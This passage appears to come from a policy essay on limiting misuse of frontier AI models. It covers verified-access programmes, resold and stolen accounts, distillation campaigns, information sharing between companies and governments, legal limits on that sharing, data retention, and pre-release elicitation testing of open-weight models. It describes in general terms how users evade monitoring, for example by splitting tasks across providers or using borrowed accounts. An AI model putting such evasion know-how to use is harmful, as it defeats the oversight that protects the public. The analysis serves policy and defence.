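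Access limits still affect professional scientists. When Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for researchers, it said that researchers in biology and chemistry would remain limited to Opus models for the time being. To qualify, a lab's principal investigator has to verify that they hold a post at an academic or nonprofit institution. At the time, the company had enrolled only its first participants in the programme that gives life scientists access to Mythos.

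Small laboratories may struggle with conditions that large companies already meet. OpenAI's biology terms mention channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, separation of duties, and a named lead for insider threats. A laboratory of three people can hardly separate duties. The approved uses include science education supervised by an institution, which might cover a student on a university course, but someone studying alone would have no institution to apply through.

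A company can also refuse an applicant over circumstances the applicant cannot change. Anthropic considers a country's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over its access. That is a reasonable security concern, but it could exclude a careful laboratory because of its government. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a somewhat more open approach. The company first offered its specialised biology model only to organisations in the United States, then opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

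Applicants need clear criteria and a way to correct mistakes. Google had published no selection criteria when it announced an earlier restricted cybersecurity model in July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher described passing the identity check and then being told that OpenAI could not verify their identity. The researcher wrote that support staff could not escalate the case, although Anthropic had accepted the researcher at once. One complaint is not enough to estimate an error rate, but an applicant in that position has no obvious remedy.

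### Stolen, resold and shared accounts

Verified accounts are valuable, so thieves may target them and their owners might be tempted to sell them. A committee of the US House of Representatives found vendors openly reselling AI accounts on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The top listings for access to Claude showed 50,000 transactions, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*. Buyers mostly used these accounts to get around regional restrictions, but people who fail a stricter check could use the same market.

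Since September 1, 2026, OpenAI has required individual members of its cybersecurity programme to sign in with a passkey held on a physical device, so someone who steals a member's password cannot get in without the device. Members who don't comply go back to ordinary access. Anthropic has given customers in its Defense Access tier until December 15, 2026 to adopt similar protection and stop using API keys, which work for anyone who has a copy.

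A passkey does not stop its owner from lending out the device or passing on the answers. Anthropic tries to limit this risk when security companies use its models for their clients. The companies' own staff must operate the model, and clients may receive only finished work, such as a report, not the model's raw output.

Access limits can fail even when very few organisations are approved. ASIS International reported in April 2026 that Anthropic was investigating claims of unauthorised access to Mythos, which it had shared with only 40 organisations at the time. OpenAI states in *Request Daybreak Access*, the current application form for its cybersecurity programme, that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A provider therefore still has to monitor verified users, who can get more dangerous answers than everyone else.

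### What companies and governments share

If someone divides a task between two companies' models, each company's logs contain only some of the parts. A customer banned by one company can also move to another that doesn't know about the ban. Cloud platforms further limit what AI companies can see. Amazon's Bedrock platform, for example, did not support human review of automated safety flags in October 2026, so Anthropic offered its cybersecurity programme there only to customers with a special exemption.

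Governments may know who is behind a proxy service when the AI company does not. On April 23, 2026, after AI companies had reported large distillation campaigns, the White House issued a memorandum. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum committed the administration to telling American AI companies about the actors and their tactics, helping companies coordinate, and developing best practices with them. The administration also said it would explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

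Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, found these promises reasonable but underwhelming, and compared them to America's ineffective response to two decades of Chinese intellectual property theft. Uren objected mainly that the memo did not mention export controls on advanced chips, which Uren considers the most effective tool. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank memo, made the same point and added that the White House had neither named the penalties it might use nor said how it would enforce them.

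Just Security was more hopeful, arguing that the threat of penalties gives the government bargaining power because it can withhold them if the companies change their behaviour. That works only if the companies believe the threat. The exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba date from May to July 2026, all after the memo. The memo may have discouraged other campaigns, but it did not end the practice.

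The administration has kept part of its promise to share information, notably through the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI. President Trump has also signed a national security memorandum ordering that advanced models be protected from distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill in Congress, would go further. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 in April 2026, sending it to the full House. The bill would require the government to identify the organisations behind distillation campaigns and the networks that supply their fraudulent accounts, and to publish a list of attackers. The president could then impose sanctions. Developers of closed models could give the government information confidentially through a voluntary scheme.

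IAPS praised the bill but noted that it did not expressly allow agencies to share this information within the government, even though officials would need it to decide on sanctions. Sanctions could also hurt bystanders, and Just Security warned that they would raise hard questions for American companies whose products use Chinese open-weight models.

Access checks and information sharing work much better against industrial-scale distillation than against small-scale misuse. A government might recognise the infrastructure behind thousands of accounts, but it is unlikely to have records on one person who asks 1,000 harmless questions. Companies would have to compare users' requests to detect a task split between them, which is far more intrusive than sharing the network addresses of known offenders.

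### Which laws limit what

Privacy law affects both what companies can tell each other and how far one company can compare its own customers' accounts. Competition law mainly restricts sharing between companies, while agreements to delete data restrict a company's comparison of its own accounts.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have exchanged some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which they belong. According to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that the companies still shared only limited information about distillation because they were unsure what competition rules allowed. Their lawyers have reason to be careful, because rivals could use discussions about customers to divide a market or agree on prices.

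According to Just Security, courts would probably accept narrow exchanges about fraudulent accounts and attack techniques. American courts usually judge such cooperation under the "rule of reason", which weighs its benefits against any harm to competition. But a company would have to assess each exchange separately, and cautious lawyers could delay a warning that is useful for only a few hours.

Cybersecurity companies had the same problem. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued a joint statement that competition law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Congress wrote that position into law in 2015. A Just Security article recommends taking both steps for AI. Its author's organisation has asked the agencies for similar guidance on AI. Guidance would be quicker, but a later administration could reverse it more easily than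 a law. The 2015 law was due to expire on September 30, 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

Within a single provider, the bigger obstacle is often a lack of history to compare. Many business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider does not keep their requests or the model's answers.

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept requests to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days by default. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Staff cannot normally read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can see content when, for example, an automated system flags it. Every access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

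Thirty days is short when evidence builds up as slowly as Khilar describes. In the earlier example, it took about nine weeks. A provider could keep a running score after deleting the conversations, but that score would still be information about a particular customer.

The 30-day minimum retention rule also leaves out the Opus models, whose answers could still be useful in an elicitation attack. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the rule applied only to Fable and Mythos models in November 2026. Customers with zero-retention agreements can still use other Claude models without leaving a history.

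Banks, hospitals and law firms objected that they could not easily let an outside company store their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the records can stay in the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems analyse recent traffic. Any warning goes to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. According to The Stack, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier.

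This arrangement should work well when a thief has stolen an honest company's credentials, because the company wants to know, but badly if the company is responsible, because the warning would go to the suspect. Anthropic also doesn't explain whether the system can compare records held in two different customers' storage, which a monitor would have to do if a campaign used both. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no retention, so for now Anthropic has accepted the gap that its 30-day rule was meant to close.

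The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law, also requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, use it for stated purposes and keep it no longer than necessary. Preventing fraud can be a legitimate interest, so the regulation doesn't forbid comparing accounts, but the company has to justify how much data it examines. Passing data to another company needs its own justification, which is easier to give for a fraudulent account's payment details than for the conversations of thousands of customers, most of them innocent. IAPS recommends that, before Congress changes the rules, the US government investigate which legal barriers prevent companies from sharing information about misuse.

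### Testing open-weight models before release

Identity checks and shared warnings cannot control what a downloaded model learns from a dataset once someone has collected it. The remaining option is a test proposed by Kaunismaa and colleagues, in which the developer of an open-weight model fine-tunes it on a stronger model's answers before release.

No developer appears to have published that exact test. OpenAI ran a related one before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned a model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that the model still performed worse than o3, one of its closed models. But OpenAI trained it with web browsing and security exercises, not with harmless answers from a stronger model, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain in an elicitation attack.

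A developer that ran the missing test would also need a standard for judging the result. A large improvement matters less if models that anyone can already download improve just as much. One useful measure is

$$A = m(F_{\text{new}}) - m(F_{\text{existing}}),$$

where $m$ is the score on a dangerous task, $F_{\text{new}}$ is the new model after fine-tuning and $F_{\text{existing}}$ is the best available open-weight model after the same fine-tuning. If they score 3.4 and 3.2, the release adds 0.2 points to what an attacker could already achieve. This comparison has a weakness of its own, because a series of releases that each add 0.2 points would soon add up to a large change.

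A legal duty to run the test would reach only some developers. IAPS estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models were about eight months behind the American frontier in spring 2026, and an American law could not easily compel their developers to test them. Developers covered by the law would need dangerous test questions and experts to grade the answers, which few companies have. They would also need permission from the company behind the stronger model, whose terms of service may forbid such training.
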